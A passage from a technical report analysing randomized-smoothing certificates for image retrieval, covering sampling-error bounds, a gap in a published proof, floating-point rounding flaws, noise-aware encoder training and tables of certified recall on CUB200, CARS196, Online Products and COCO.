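With α′ = 0.0025 and F = 1, the settings above give ε = 0.017, a tenth of the coordinate-by-coordinate bound. The dimension now appears only inside the logarithm.

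The margin depends on two distances, each between two estimated embeddings. Each embedding can be off by ε, so the margin can be off by 4ε. Wu and colleagues divide the failure probability α = 0.01 by four to cover the four uses of the bound, and subtract 4 × 0.017 = 0.068 from the estimated margin. A margin of 0.4 becomes 0.332, and its radius falls from 0.25σ to 0.21σ. Any estimated margin of 0.068 or less gets no certificate. Embeddings with ten times as many dimensions would raise the amount subtracted only to 0.075, and lowering α to 0.0001 would raise it to 0.081. The small effect of α agrees with their experiments, in which certified recall hardly changed with α.

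*Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* uses a Bernstein bound for the same purpose. With L = ln(2(k + 1)/α), the error of the query's embedding is at most

κ = (L + √(L² + 18nL)) / (3n).

For large n this is close to √(2L/n), about 13% less than Wu and colleagues' formula gives for the same error probability. A larger saving comes from the gallery, whose embeddings carry no noise in this system. Only the query's embedding has a sampling error, so the margin can be off by 2κ, or 0.029 for k = 128 and n = 100,000. The bound also covers every gallery image at once. If ĝ(q) lies within κ of g(q), its distance to any fixed point is off by at most κ, so the system needs no correction for the size of the gallery. (The paper divides α by two for the two distances, which is unnecessary for the same reason.)

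Other bounds do not involve the dimension at all. Replacing one of the n noisy copies moves the average embedding by at most 2F/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent samples, then limits how far the error can exceed its expected length. The expected length is at most F/√n. Together these give

ε = F(1 + √(2 ln(1/α′))) / √n.

For α′ = 0.0025, this is 0.014 instead of 0.017, regardless of k, and RetrievalGuard's total allowance would fall from 0.068 to 0.056.

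Estimating a single number, such as the position of g(q) along the line between two gallery embeddings, also avoids dependence on the dimension. At α = 0.01 and n = 100,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 0.010 for one competitor, compared with 0.013 for the whole vector. But each further competitor needs its own bound, while the vector bound covers all directions. The vector bound is therefore better beyond about 34 competitors. For 60,000 competitors, its allowance is still 0.013, while the separate bounds give 0.018.

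### When the samples choose the image

Wu and colleagues' proof of their margin allowance, in Appendix B, has a gap. The proof must show that the nearest wrong image is not much closer than it appears and that the nearest right image is not much farther away than it appears.

The argument works for the wrong images. Let x* be the wrong image that is truly nearest to the query. The choice of x* does not depend on the samples, so the bound for a fixed image applies, and the true distance of x* is at least its estimated distance minus 2ε. The smallest estimate among the wrong images is no larger than the estimate for x*, so subtracting 2ε from the smallest estimate also gives a lower bound on the true distance of x*.

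For the right images, the proof applies the same bound to x⁺, the right image that appears nearest. But x⁺ is selected using the same samples, so its distance is more likely to be underestimated. Suppose a query has 100 right images at the same true distance, and each estimate has an independent 1% chance of being too small by more than the allowance. There is a 63% chance that at least one estimate is too small by that much, and x⁺ will then be one of those images. The bound therefore fails much more often for x⁺ than for an image chosen before sampling.

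None of the papers discusses this gap, so the repairs and figures below are this report's own analysis. The simplest repair is to require the error bound to hold for the query and every gallery image at once, by replacing α/4 with α/(|C| + 1). The bound then covers whichever image the samples select. For k = 128, n = 100,000 and 60,000 gallery images, the total allowance rises from 0.068 to 0.093, and the radius for an estimated margin of 0.4 falls from 0.21σ to 0.19σ.

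A single query needs a smaller correction. Since x* is fixed, the correction only has to cover the query, x* and the right images. Online Products has about five images per class, so a query has about four right images and the allowance is 0.069. Alternatively, the system can choose x⁺ with one set of samples and estimate its distance with another. The choice is then independent of the errors in the second set, so the published allowance is valid without correction.

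Under the bound that does not depend on the dimension, an average of 100,000 copies has an error above 0.017 with probability at most 0.00007. The allowance of 0.068 therefore holds with a failure probability of 0.01 for any query with up to about 140 right images. The three benchmarks in the paper have roughly 5, 60 and 80 images per class, so the gap in the proof does not affect the radii reported at these settings.

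Correcting for the whole gallery also helps in a working system, which computes the gallery's averages once and stores them. A single inaccurate average can then invalidate the certificates of many queries. The argument about x* also assumes that nobody chose the query by looking at the stored averages. If every stored average is within ε of the truth, neither problem arises, and each new query adds only the small chance that its own average is wrong.

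The table compares the amounts to subtract from the margin at n = 100,000, k = 128 and α = 0.01.

| Bound | Noise on | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| RetrievalGuard as published | query and gallery | 0.068 |
| The same, corrected for 60,000 gallery images | query and gallery | 0.093 |
| McDiarmid, corrected for 60,000 gallery images | query and gallery | 0.083 |
| Bernstein form of 2026 | query only | 0.029 |
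| McDiarmid | query only | 0.026 |

Leaving the gallery free of noise saves far more than changing the inequality, but it gives up the protection against altered gallery images.

### How often the system abstains

Both retrieval papers report how often the estimated search finds the right image but the corrected margin is too small for a certificate. Wu and colleagues measured this on Online Products with σ = 1 and α = 0.01, and the 2026 study measured it for composed retrieval.

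| Noisy copies | RetrievalGuard (2022) | Composed retrieval (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | 38% |
| 25,000 | – | 24% |
| 50,000 | – | 17% |
| 75,000 | – | 13% |
| 100,000 | about 4% | – |

Both series fall almost in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the share of abstentions takes about four times as many copies. Under this rule, the series that starts at 38% would fall to 24%, 17% and 14% in the next three rows, and the one that starts at 14% would fall to 4.4% at 100,000 copies. The allowance shrinks at the same rate, which suggests that small margins are spread fairly evenly just above zero. If the trend continues, composed retrieval would need about 900,000 copies to reach 4%.

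Only the query carries noise in composed retrieval, so the allowance is no larger there, and the higher rates must come from more margins being close to zero. For one larger encoder, GME-Qwen2-VL 2B, the researchers reduced n to 1,000 to save time and reported its robustness against actual attacks. A certificate at that setting would require an image margin above 0.29 if the text contributed nothing, even with only 128 dimensions and α = 0.01.

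Pautov and colleagues, who certify the nearest class prototype rather than the nearest gallery image, abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of test images. These rates hardly changed when they lowered α from 0.01 to 0.0001. Their algorithm adds noisy copies in batches, rather than fixing n, until the confidence interval of the nearest prototype lies below all others or it reaches 500,000 copies.

This creates another selection problem. Every check is another chance to stop on a misleading estimate, but the stated error probability, α times the number of classes, covers only one check. Giving the i-th check an error probability of α/(i(i + 1)) fixes this, because these probabilities never add up to more than α. Liang describes an alternative called a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability 1 − α, however often one checks them.

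### Why estimated distances are too long

The average embedding ĝ(q) differs from g(q) by a random error, and this error makes squared distances too large on average. If all embeddings have length 1, the expected squared distance from ĝ(q) to a fixed point c is

‖g(q) − c‖² + (1 − ‖g(q)‖²)/n.

The error is as likely to point towards c as away from it, so its first-order effect cancels on average, but its squared length always adds to the squared distance. With ten copies and ‖g(q)‖ = 0.7, a true distance of 0.50 appears as about 0.55. With 1,000 copies, it appears as 0.5005.

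Pautov and colleagues remove the bias with two independent averages, ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, each from its own n noisy copies. They replace the squared length of ĝ − c by the inner product

(ĝ₁ − c)·(ĝ₂ − c).

The errors of the two averages are independent, so their product averages to zero and the expected value of the estimate is exactly ‖g(q) − c‖². Using two independent averages doubles the number of copies. To get an interval, the estimate is expanded into three random terms, each given a third of the error probability. One term averages n² products, but each copy appears in n of them, so the products are not independent. Hoeffding's inequality must therefore use n as the number of samples for this term, not n².

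Ranking often doesn't require pairing. If only the query is noisy, the bias is the same for every gallery image, so it cancels when we subtract one squared distance from another. The distance to the plane midway between two gallery images depends only on that difference, so a single set of copies estimates it without bias.

If the system also averages the gallery embeddings, each gallery image adds its own bias of (1 − ‖g(c)‖²)/n. With ten copies, this adds 0.019 to the squared distance of an image whose smoothed embedding has length 0.9, and 0.075 if the length is 0.5. Images whose noisy copies have similar embeddings get a smaller bias, so they can move ahead of others at nearly the same distance. RetrievalGuard's certificate remains valid despite the bias, because its allowance covers the full length of the error in each embedding.

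### Exact intervals for votes

For votes, where each noisy copy either matches or does not, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval therefore bounds the true share of matches directly, without a general inequality such as Hoeffding's. Its lower end is the share p at which the probability of getting at least as many matches as observed is α. If all n copies match, p is α^(1/n).

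The difference between the exact interval and Hoeffding's inequality is largest when the votes are nearly unanimous. With 100,000 matches out of 100,000 and α = 0.001, the exact interval gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of 3.81σ, while Hoeffding's inequality gives p = 0.9941 and a radius of 2.52σ. With 90% matches, the two radii are 1.26σ and 1.25σ.

The selection problem remains even with this interval. Cohen and colleagues choose the leading label with a small first sample and bound its share with a second, so their one-sided radius is valid. The two-sided radius also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Delattre and colleagues point out that earlier work split α between the leader's interval and the runner-up's, even though the votes had determined which labels these were. They give a counterexample and show that dividing α by the number of labels is safe.

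This correction weakens the bounds when there are a thousand labels, so Delattre and colleagues first draw 100 copies and use them to group the labels. The top few labels stay separate, and the rest share one group. They then draw 10,000 new copies to compute bounds for each group, of which there are typically three to five. A retrieval system that counts how often each gallery image ranks first could group its images in the same way. Grouping does not work for averaged distances, because the distances to several images do not add up to a single distance for the group.

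### Rounding errors

All these intervals assume that the computer adds Gaussian noise exactly, but it rounds the sum of a pixel value and a noise value to the nearest number it can store. This rounding can leave a trace of the original pixel value in the result. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, use such traces to produce false certificates.

Their simplest example has one pixel and a fixed value a = 210/255. The classifier subtracts a from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly the original input. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, it returns 1 for practically all noisy copies of a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a with Hoeffding's inequality, and 1.9 with the exact interval. Yet the vote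 changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away. More samples would only make the false radius larger.

The proofs rely on the overlap between the noisy copies of two similar images. Voráček and Hein found that rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. At σ = 1, most pixel values have another value at most two brightness steps away that could have produced the same noisy result in fewer than 99% of cases. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If half of them change in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed image is below one in five million.

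Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier that gets a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each has an adversarial image within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could add a component like this to an ordinary network to pass an audit on known test images. An encoder for image search could contain the same component, since the certificates for distances and embeddings depend on the same overlap. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, sound and unsound certificates were very similar, so accidental errors of this size seem unlikely.

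For images, a sound procedure requires almost no extra computation because pixel values come from a fixed grid, such as multiples of 1/255. If x is on the grid, rounding the noise to the grid and then adding it to x gives the same result as adding exact Gaussian noise and rounding the sum. The rounding then no longer depends on the original image, so we can treat it as the first step of the encoder. The theorems still apply because they hold for any encoder. The additions must be exact, for instance in whole numbers, and if the system resizes images before adding noise, it must round them to the grid again after resizing.

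*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every rounded result. It demonstrates this for linear models and exact verification methods, but leaves open how floating-point attacks interact with the failure probability of randomized smoothing.

Rounding matters more as encoders grow, because large models often run at low precision to save memory. The composed-retrieval experiments with GME-Qwen2-VL 2B used the 16-bit format bfloat16 for all computations. Between 1 and 2, where many noisy pixel values fall, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/128, which are about two brightness steps apart. A system can still use bfloat16 safely if it adds the noise exactly on a grid and converts the noisy copy afterwards, because the conversion then also counts as part of the encoder.

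## Training encoders for noise, and the certified recall measured

A search can certify a ranking only if the smoothed distances to right and wrong images differ by more than the sampling error, and strong noise tends to remove that difference. At σ = 1, the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white, and the noise across a 224 × 224 colour image has a norm of about 388. Wu and colleagues point out that images with this much noise hardly overlap with the natural photographs an encoder normally learns from.

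An encoder trained only on clean photographs reacts mainly to the noise. If it scatters the noisy copies over the whole sphere, their average distance to every gallery image is about the same. If it sends them all to one region, the same gallery images are closest whatever the query shows. With 100,000 copies and a gallery of 1,000 images, two estimated distances must differ by about 0.016 before the system can rank them, so 0.69 and 0.70 count as a tie.

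Large shapes and areas of colour survive the noise, however, because averaging over a block of 16 × 16 pixels reduces noise with σ = 1 to a sixteenth of the brightness range. An encoder can learn to rely on these features if it is trained on noisy images.

### Training on noisy images

Kakizaki and colleagues train with the triplet loss, a standard way to teach an encoder similarity. Each training example consists of an image x, an image x⁺ of the same class and an image x⁻ of another class. In its usual form the loss is

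max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖ − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖ + m),

which is zero once x⁻ is farther from x than x⁺ is, by at least m. They set m to 0.2 and add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images at every update, with the same σ as in the later search.

This directly widens the gap that a certificate depends on. Because the loss is never smaller than the expression inside the maximum, an average loss of L over the noise means that the average distance to x⁻ exceeds the average distance to x⁺ by at least m − L. For a triplet that the encoder has fitted perfectly, the averages of the half-distances differ by at least 0.1, about six times the difference needed to allow for sampling error. The difference can be smaller for new images.

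The argument applies when both images of each pair are noisy, but the smoothed distance has noise on only one. The encoder must place a noisy query near a clean gallery image, and training only on noisy images gives it no examples of such pairs. Leaving x⁺ and x⁻ clean during training would more closely match the search used to defend against query attacks.

Wu and colleagues use a margin loss instead, with independent noise z₁, z₂ and z₃ on the three images:

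max(0, ‖h(x + z₁) − h(x⁺ + z₂)‖ − β + 0.2) + max(0, β − ‖h(x + z₁) − h(x⁻ + z₃)‖ + 0.2).

The threshold β starts at 1.2 and changes during training. At the starting value, the loss pulls images of the same class to within 1.0 of each other and pushes images of different classes at least 1.4 apart. RetrievalGuard averages the embeddings of both query and gallery over noise, so here the noise in training matches the noise in the search.

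Adversarial training is no substitute for training on noise. *Feature-Space Smoothing* reports a test of LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. Gaussian noise lowered its classification accuracy from 92.4% to 80.4% with the ordinary image encoder. The drop was larger with two encoders trained on attacked images, from 93.4% to 72.8% with FARE and from 88.2% to 59.2% with TeCoA. Combining the two kinds of training may still help. Kakizaki and colleagues suggest trying adversarial training for image retrieval because it enlarged the certified radii of smoothed classifiers.

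### Adding modules to a frozen encoder

Retraining a large encoder such as CLIP takes a lot of compute and changes the embeddings that other parts of a system rely on. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add one small network before it and another after it.

The first is a denoiser P with about 10 million parameters, which tries to restore the clean image. Its loss adds two terms, the second with a fixed weight:

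- 1 − the average cosine similarity between h(P(x + z)) and h(x)
- the average of ‖x − P(x + z)‖

The first term compares the restored image's embedding with the original's, and the second compares their pixels. A restored image can be close to the original in most pixels and still lack a detail that the encoder depends on.

The second network, the mapper, takes the embedding of the denoised image and the noise level, and adds a correction to the embedding. It has three blocks, and its loss has three terms. The main term is again one minus the average cosine similarity to the clean embedding. The second penalises differences between corrected and clean embeddings in the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, so that later stages receive their usual kind of input. The third penalises any correction when the noise level is zero. Xia and colleagues train the denoiser first and the mapper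 second, using eight noisy copies of each image and no labels.

The main loss term equals 2(1 − Ŝ), where Ŝ is the Gaussian robustness score, so training the mapper directly optimizes the score that determines the certified radius. The certificate remains valid as long as the system rescales the corrected embedding to length 1, because the denoiser, encoder and mapper together then count as a single encoder. Since the mapper is trained to match the original encoder's embeddings of clean images, the system can keep the gallery embeddings it has already stored.

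This training makes an image's embedding more stable. Unlike the triplet loss, it does not compare the image with non-matching images, so it does not move the right gallery image away from the wrong ones.

*Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* changes the noise rather than the network. It computes a correction for each photograph without any training, using the text instruction as a stand-in for the image the user wants. The paper applies this method to CIRR and GeneCIS, two benchmarks for searching with a picture and a text, but its radii have not been proven to hold when the search receives altered photographs.

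### Certified recall on products, birds and cars

Wu and colleagues published the first certified recall for image search in 2022. They used ResNet50, a medium-sized image network pretrained on ImageNet, with 128-dimensional embeddings, 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.01. For Online Products, they trained on 11,318 classes and tested on 1,000 others, or about 5,000 images at roughly five per class. They also used CUB200, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and CARS196, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. For both, they trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half.

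Wu and colleagues present certified recall as curves that fall as the radius grows. On Online Products, the encoder trained on noisy images did better than the one trained on clean images at all four noise levels, from 0.1 to 1. Stronger noise lowered certified recall at small radii but extended the curve to larger ones. RetrievalGuard cannot certify a radius above 1.35σ, so the curve ends no later than 0.135 at σ = 0.1 and 1.35 at σ = 1. Embeddings with more dimensions gave higher certified recall, which Wu and colleagues attribute to larger margins between classes.

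Kakizaki and colleagues also used ResNet50 with 128 dimensions and the same three datasets, but they ranked images by smoothed distance, and their guarantees covered positions further down the list. They drew 100 queries and a gallery of 1,000 images, and set the failure probability to 0.01. Without smoothing, Recall@1, Recall@50 and Recall@300 were 45%, 96% and 100% on CUB200, 56%, 96% and 98% on CARS196, and 75%, 100% and 100% on Online Products.

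The next table gives their results for query attacks, with percentages for K = 1, 50 and 300 in each cell. The certified columns give the percentage of queries for which a correct image is guaranteed to stay among the top K.

| Dataset | Training images | σ | n | Recall | Certified at 0.01 | Certified at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | clean | 1.0 | 100,000 | 0 / 9 / 52 | 0 / 5 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
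| CUB200 | noisy | 0.1 | 100,000 | 14 / 88 / 100 | 0 / 19 / 60 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CUB200 | noisy | 1.0 | 100,000 | 3 / 42 / 85 | 2 / 25 / 65 | 1 / 14 / 42 |
| CUB200 | noisy | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 4 / 61 / 92 | 3 / 40 / 82 | 1 / 19 / 54 |
| CARS196 | clean | 1.0 | 100,000 | 0 / 7 / 52 | 0 / 0 / 23 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| CARS196 | noisy | 0.1 | 100,000 | 27 / 91 / 99 | 1 / 41 / 76 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CARS196 | noisy | 1.0 | 100,000 | 1 / 30 / 74 | 0 / 20 / 44 | 0 / 13 / 32 |
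| CARS196 | noisy | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 6 / 43 / 88 | 3 / 30 / 72 | 0 / 15 / 40 |
| Online Products | clean | 1.0 | 100,000 | 0 / 6 / 21 | 0 / 2 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 5 |
| Online Products | noisy | 0.1 | 100,000 | 19 / 58 / 86 | 3 / 16 / 39 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Online Products | noisy | 1.0 | 100,000 | 6 / 33 / 62 | 3 / 24 / 42 | 0 / 6 / 21 |
| Online Products | noisy | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 11 / 47 / 76 | 7 / 33 / 61 | 1 / 9 / 27 |

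(The paper prints the recall for CARS196 at σ = 0.1 twice, with different values, although recall does not depend on the radius. One set repeats the row for clean training at σ = 1 and is probably a copying error, so the table above uses the other.)

For candidate attacks, the noise is added to the gallery images. The encoder trained on clean images certified nothing in this setting, and its recall at σ = 1 was at most 4% even at K = 300. The table shows results for the encoders trained on noisy images.

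| Dataset | σ | n | Recall | Certified at 0.01 | Certified at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 13 / 84 / 99 | 0 / 27 / 66 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CUB200 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 0 / 42 / 80 | 0 / 28 / 60 | 0 / 16 / 39 |
| CUB200 | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 8 / 58 / 94 | 1 / 41 / 80 | 0 / 21 / 47 |
| CARS196 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 17 / 84 / 98 | 1 / 37 / 72 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CARS196 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 0 / 22 / 64 | 0 / 4 / 45 | 0 / 1 / 30 |
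| CARS196 | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 0 / 33 / 82 | 0 / 20 / 62 | 0 / 3 / 34 |
| Online Products | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 / 54 / 78 | 1 / 19 / 47 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Online Products | 1.0 | 100,000 | 1 / 26 / 61 | 0 / 19 / 39 | 0 / 6 / 23 |
| Online Products | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 1 / 33 / 71 | 1 / 25 / 56 | 0 / 10 / 29 |

The recall columns are lower bounds, because Kakizaki and colleagues count a correct image only if its worst possible rank, given the sampling error, is within the top K. The fall in Recall@1 on CUB200 from 45% to 3% is therefore partly a real loss and partly due to ranks that can't be determined from 100,000 noisy copies. The second part is large, since using ten times as many copies raises the certified Recall@50 from 42% to 61% without any change to the search itself.

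With only 100 queries, small differences could be due to chance. A certified recall of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 34%, and the difference between 2% and 3% is a single query.

### How much of this is better than chance

Guarantees about the top 50 or top 300 of 1,000 images are weak. On the test sets for birds and cars, a search that ignores the query and always returns the gallery in the same random order would place at least one image of the right class in the top 50 for about 40% of queries, and in the top 300 for about 95%. This is because each test set has about 100 classes, so each place in the list has about a 1% chance of holding an image of the right class. An attack on the images cannot change the order, so this recall is certified at any radius.

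On these two datasets, the highest certified recall in either table is 41% at K = 50 and 82% at K = 300, both at the smaller radius. At K = 1, the highest is 3%, while the fixed list would reach 1%. The smoothed search is far more useful than the fixed list when nobody attacks it, with a Recall@50 of around 90% at σ = 0.1, but its guarantees so far are hardly better than those of the fixed list, which ignores the query. This is partly because the test is strict and also fails an image that might rise too far.

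The same comparison cannot be made for Online Products because the paper's description of the gallery does not match its results. With about five images per class, 1,000 images drawn at random from the 60,501 test images would contain a correct match for only about one query in ten. The reported recall without smoothing reaches 100%, so the gallery must have been selected more narrowly than the paper describes.

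### What the noise level trades

In the first table, lowering σ from 1.0 to 0.1 more than doubles Recall@50 on birds and triples it on cars, but certified recall at radius 0.05 drops to zero everywhere. The pairwise radius explains the zeros. If a correct image has a smoothed distance of 0.45, a rival must be at 0.49 or more when σ = 1, and at 0.81 or more when σ = 0.1, for the correct image to stay ahead under any alteration of norm 0.05. A half-distance of 0.81 means the embeddings point in clearly opposed directions, and few gallery images are that far from a query.

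At radius 0.01, neither noise level is always better. The rival has to be at a distance of at least 0.53 for σ = 0.1, which many wrong images satisfy, and at least 0.458 for σ = 1. At σ = 1, the attack accounts for only 0.008 of the required gap, half as much as the sampling error. More noisy copies therefore help more at the smaller radius. On CUB200, they raise the certified Recall@50 from 25% to 40% at radius 0.01 and from 14% to 19% at radius 0.05.

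The best σ thus depends on the desired radius, the number of copies the available compute allows, and how well the encoder handles noise. Xia and colleagues' measurements show the encoder's effect most clearly. They certified the image embeddings of CLIP and two similar encoders, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, all trained on image-text pairs. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The modules were trained on 5,000 other photographs of the same 50 classes. The table gives the mean radius within which the smoothed embedding's cosine similarity to the clean embedding stays above 0.5.

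| Encoder | σ = 0.25, alone | σ = 0.25, with modules | σ = 0.5, alone | σ = 0.5, with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Doubling the noise shrinks the radius of the unmodified CLIP encoder and reduces that of EVA-CLIP to nearly zero. With the denoiser and mapper, doubling the noise enlarges the radius of all three encoders. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.101 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between noisy copies and the clean image, and a radius of 0.455 corresponds to a similarity of 0.89.

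These radii probably don't account for sampling error. The paper mentions a lower confidence bound for its voting baseline but not for the robustness score. With Hoeffding's inequality and a failure probability of 0.001, the radius of 0.455 would fall to about 0.38.

Even a radius of 0.455 allows only small pixel changes. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. An alteration of that norm, spread evenly over all of them, changes each value by 0.455/388 ≈ 0.0012, or 0.3 of a brightness step. Image files can store only whole steps, so in practice the radius covers a one-step change in about 13,500 values, or 9% of them. The smaller radius in the recall tables, 0.01, covers a one-step change in six values.

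### From stable embeddings to found captions

Xia and colleagues also tested whether the search result itself stays the same. Using the test set of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written captions, they searched the captions of 5,000 photographs with a photograph as the query. The original CLIP encoders ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of queries, and the original SigLIP 2 encoders did so for 67.7%. The table shows the percentage of queries for which a correct caption was certified to rank first, using both modules.

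| Encoder | σ | Radius 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.125 | 51.9 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 0.068 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 45.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 0.100 |
| CLIP | 0.5 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.035 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.125 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.115 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0.141 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.5 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 0.103 |

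Here the middle noise level gives the largest mean radius for both encoders. The mean radii for a correct caption in the top five are about 10% larger. For SigLIP 2, for example, the mean radius is 0.155 instead of 0.141.

The same encoders did much better at sorting ImageNet photographs into 50 classes. With CLIP at σ = 0.5, the mean radius was 0.82, more than twenty times that for captions and almost the same as the 0.83 from an ordinary majority vote. The mean radius was 0.34 without the modules, 0.62 with only the mapper and 0.73 with only the denoiser. Xia and colleagues attribute the poor result on COCO to the captions, many of which describe similar scenes and lie close together, whereas the 50 class prototypes are far apart. This is consistent with the modules' training, which never separates rival candidates. Another possible cause is that the modules were trained on the same ImageNet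 classes but never on COCO.

Some of the COCO figures are hard to reconcile with the published certificate. In the earlier example, where the best match had a similarity of 0.8 and its rival 0.4, the threshold γ for first place was 0.94. At that threshold, certifying a radius of 2σ requires noisy copies with an average similarity of 0.9999 to the clean embedding. On ImageNet, CLIP's mean radius at σ = 0.25 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.92. Yet the table lists 9.3% of CLIP's queries as certified at 2σ for σ = 0.25, and 16.8% for σ = 0.125. Either COCO photographs are far more stable under noise than ImageNet photographs, or the computation differs from the formula. The table also lists fewer CLIP queries as certified for the top five (17.3%) than for first place (19.6%) at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.125, which is impossible under a consistent certificate. The comparison between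 noise levels may still hold after a correction, but the shares at large radii need confirmation.

### Certified and attacked

A certificate gives a lower limit on the true safe radius, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. Xia and colleagues measured both limits for embedding similarity. They attacked the protected encoders, with full access to all parts, using projected gradient descent (PGD) and APGD. PGD takes repeated small steps in the most harmful direction, and APGD is a stronger version that adapts its step size. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs for which CLIP's similarity stayed above 0.5, at σ = 0.5 with both modules.

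| Norm of the alteration | Certified | After PGD | After APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | at most 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | at most 0.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 4 | at most 0.8% | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | at most 0.8% | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | at most 0.8% | 34.2% | 0.6% |

The mean certified radius is 0.455, but more than half of the photographs withstand APGD, the stronger attack, at norm 4, almost nine times that radius. Some of this gap comes from the certificate, which uses only the average similarity and must allow for the worst encoder with that average. Some of it comes from the limits of the attacks. At norm 4, replacing PGD with APGD lowers the share of photographs that withstand the attack from 98.8% to 58.2%, and a better attack might lower it further. The gap therefore limits how much a tighter certificate could gain, but how much of that gain is achievable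 remains unknown.

In the test with 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy was still 86.2% after APGD at norm 16, although almost no embedding kept a similarity above 0.5. The attack pushed the embeddings away from their clean positions in any direction, whereas an attacker who wants a wrong result would push them towards the boundary between classes. The accuracy after this attack is therefore little evidence of how safe the classification is.

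Kakizaki and colleagues report recall under attack only for their deterministic defence, which tracks bounds through the network layer by layer, and not for smoothed distances. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed query attacks to change every pixel by up to 0.1. An adversarially trained encoder kept a Recall@10 of 100% under attack, although its certified recall was zero. An encoder trained to tighten the bounds had a recall of 98% under attack and a certified recall of 66%. An encoder can therefore strongly resist a particular attack even when its certified recall is zero. But this attack was mild, since it tried to raise one randomly chosen wrong image in the ranking, which by itself moves a correct image down by only one place.

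### Which figures one can compare

The radii in these papers guarantee different things, even where they share a dataset and an encoder.

| Measurement | What stays safe within the radius | Searched images or texts | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetrievalGuard | the right label in first place | about 5,000 product images, or the test halves of CUB200 and CARS196 | 100,000 |
| Smoothed distances | one right image within the top K | 1,000 images | 100,000 or 1,000,000 |
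| Embedding similarity | a cosine above 0.5 to the clean embedding | none | 10,000 |
| Caption search | the original encoder's first caption | captions of 5,000 photographs | 10,000 |

The mean radius of 0.455 is therefore not a retrieval radius, and it does not show that CLIP with the added modules is nine times as robust as a search certified at 0.05. A similarity of 0.5 to the clean embedding can be more than enough to keep the top result ahead of a distant rival, but far too little if the rival is a near-duplicate.

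Gallery size alone can change recall considerably. Kakizaki and colleagues report an unsmoothed Recall@1 of 75% on Online Products, compared with 63.1% for Zhou and colleagues' ordinary encoder, but they searched only 1,000 images, which leaves far fewer chances for a wrong one to come first. The two retrieval certificates for ResNet50 also differ in gallery size, loss, and how they count sampling error. Kakizaki and colleagues discuss RetrievalGuard but did not run it on their own gallery, so their results don't show whether averaging distances or averaging embeddings certifies more queries. The deterministic results on digits use another scale, because they limit the change to each pixel separately. On a 28 × 28 image, a change of 0.1 in every pixel has a Euclidean norm of 2.8.

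## Computing cost, and what the guarantee covers

An ordinary image search runs its encoder once per query, while a smoothed search runs it once per noisy copy. The certified recall figures above used at least 100,000 copies of each image to which noise was added. Kakizaki and colleagues count 101,000 encoder runs to check one query against a gallery of 1,000 images if the attacker can alter the query, and 100,000,001 if the attacker can alter the gallery.

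### Where the encoder runs go

The totals differ so much because the system adds noise only to the images the attacker controls. Against a query attack, it encodes 100,000 noisy copies of one query and 1,000 clean gallery images. Against a candidate attack, it encodes 100,000 noisy copies of every gallery image and one clean query. Encoding one noisy image takes the same compute under either attack.

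The system can process the gallery images in advance. Protection against candidate attacks then takes 100,000 runs for each image added to the gallery, but only one run per query. Protection against query attacks takes 100,000 runs for every new query.

| System, with a gallery of 1,000 images | Runs in advance | Runs per query |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1,000 | 1 |
| Smoothed distance, query attack | 1,000 | 100,000 |
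| Smoothed distance, candidate attack | 100,000,000 | 1 |
| RetrievalGuard, noise on both sides | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |

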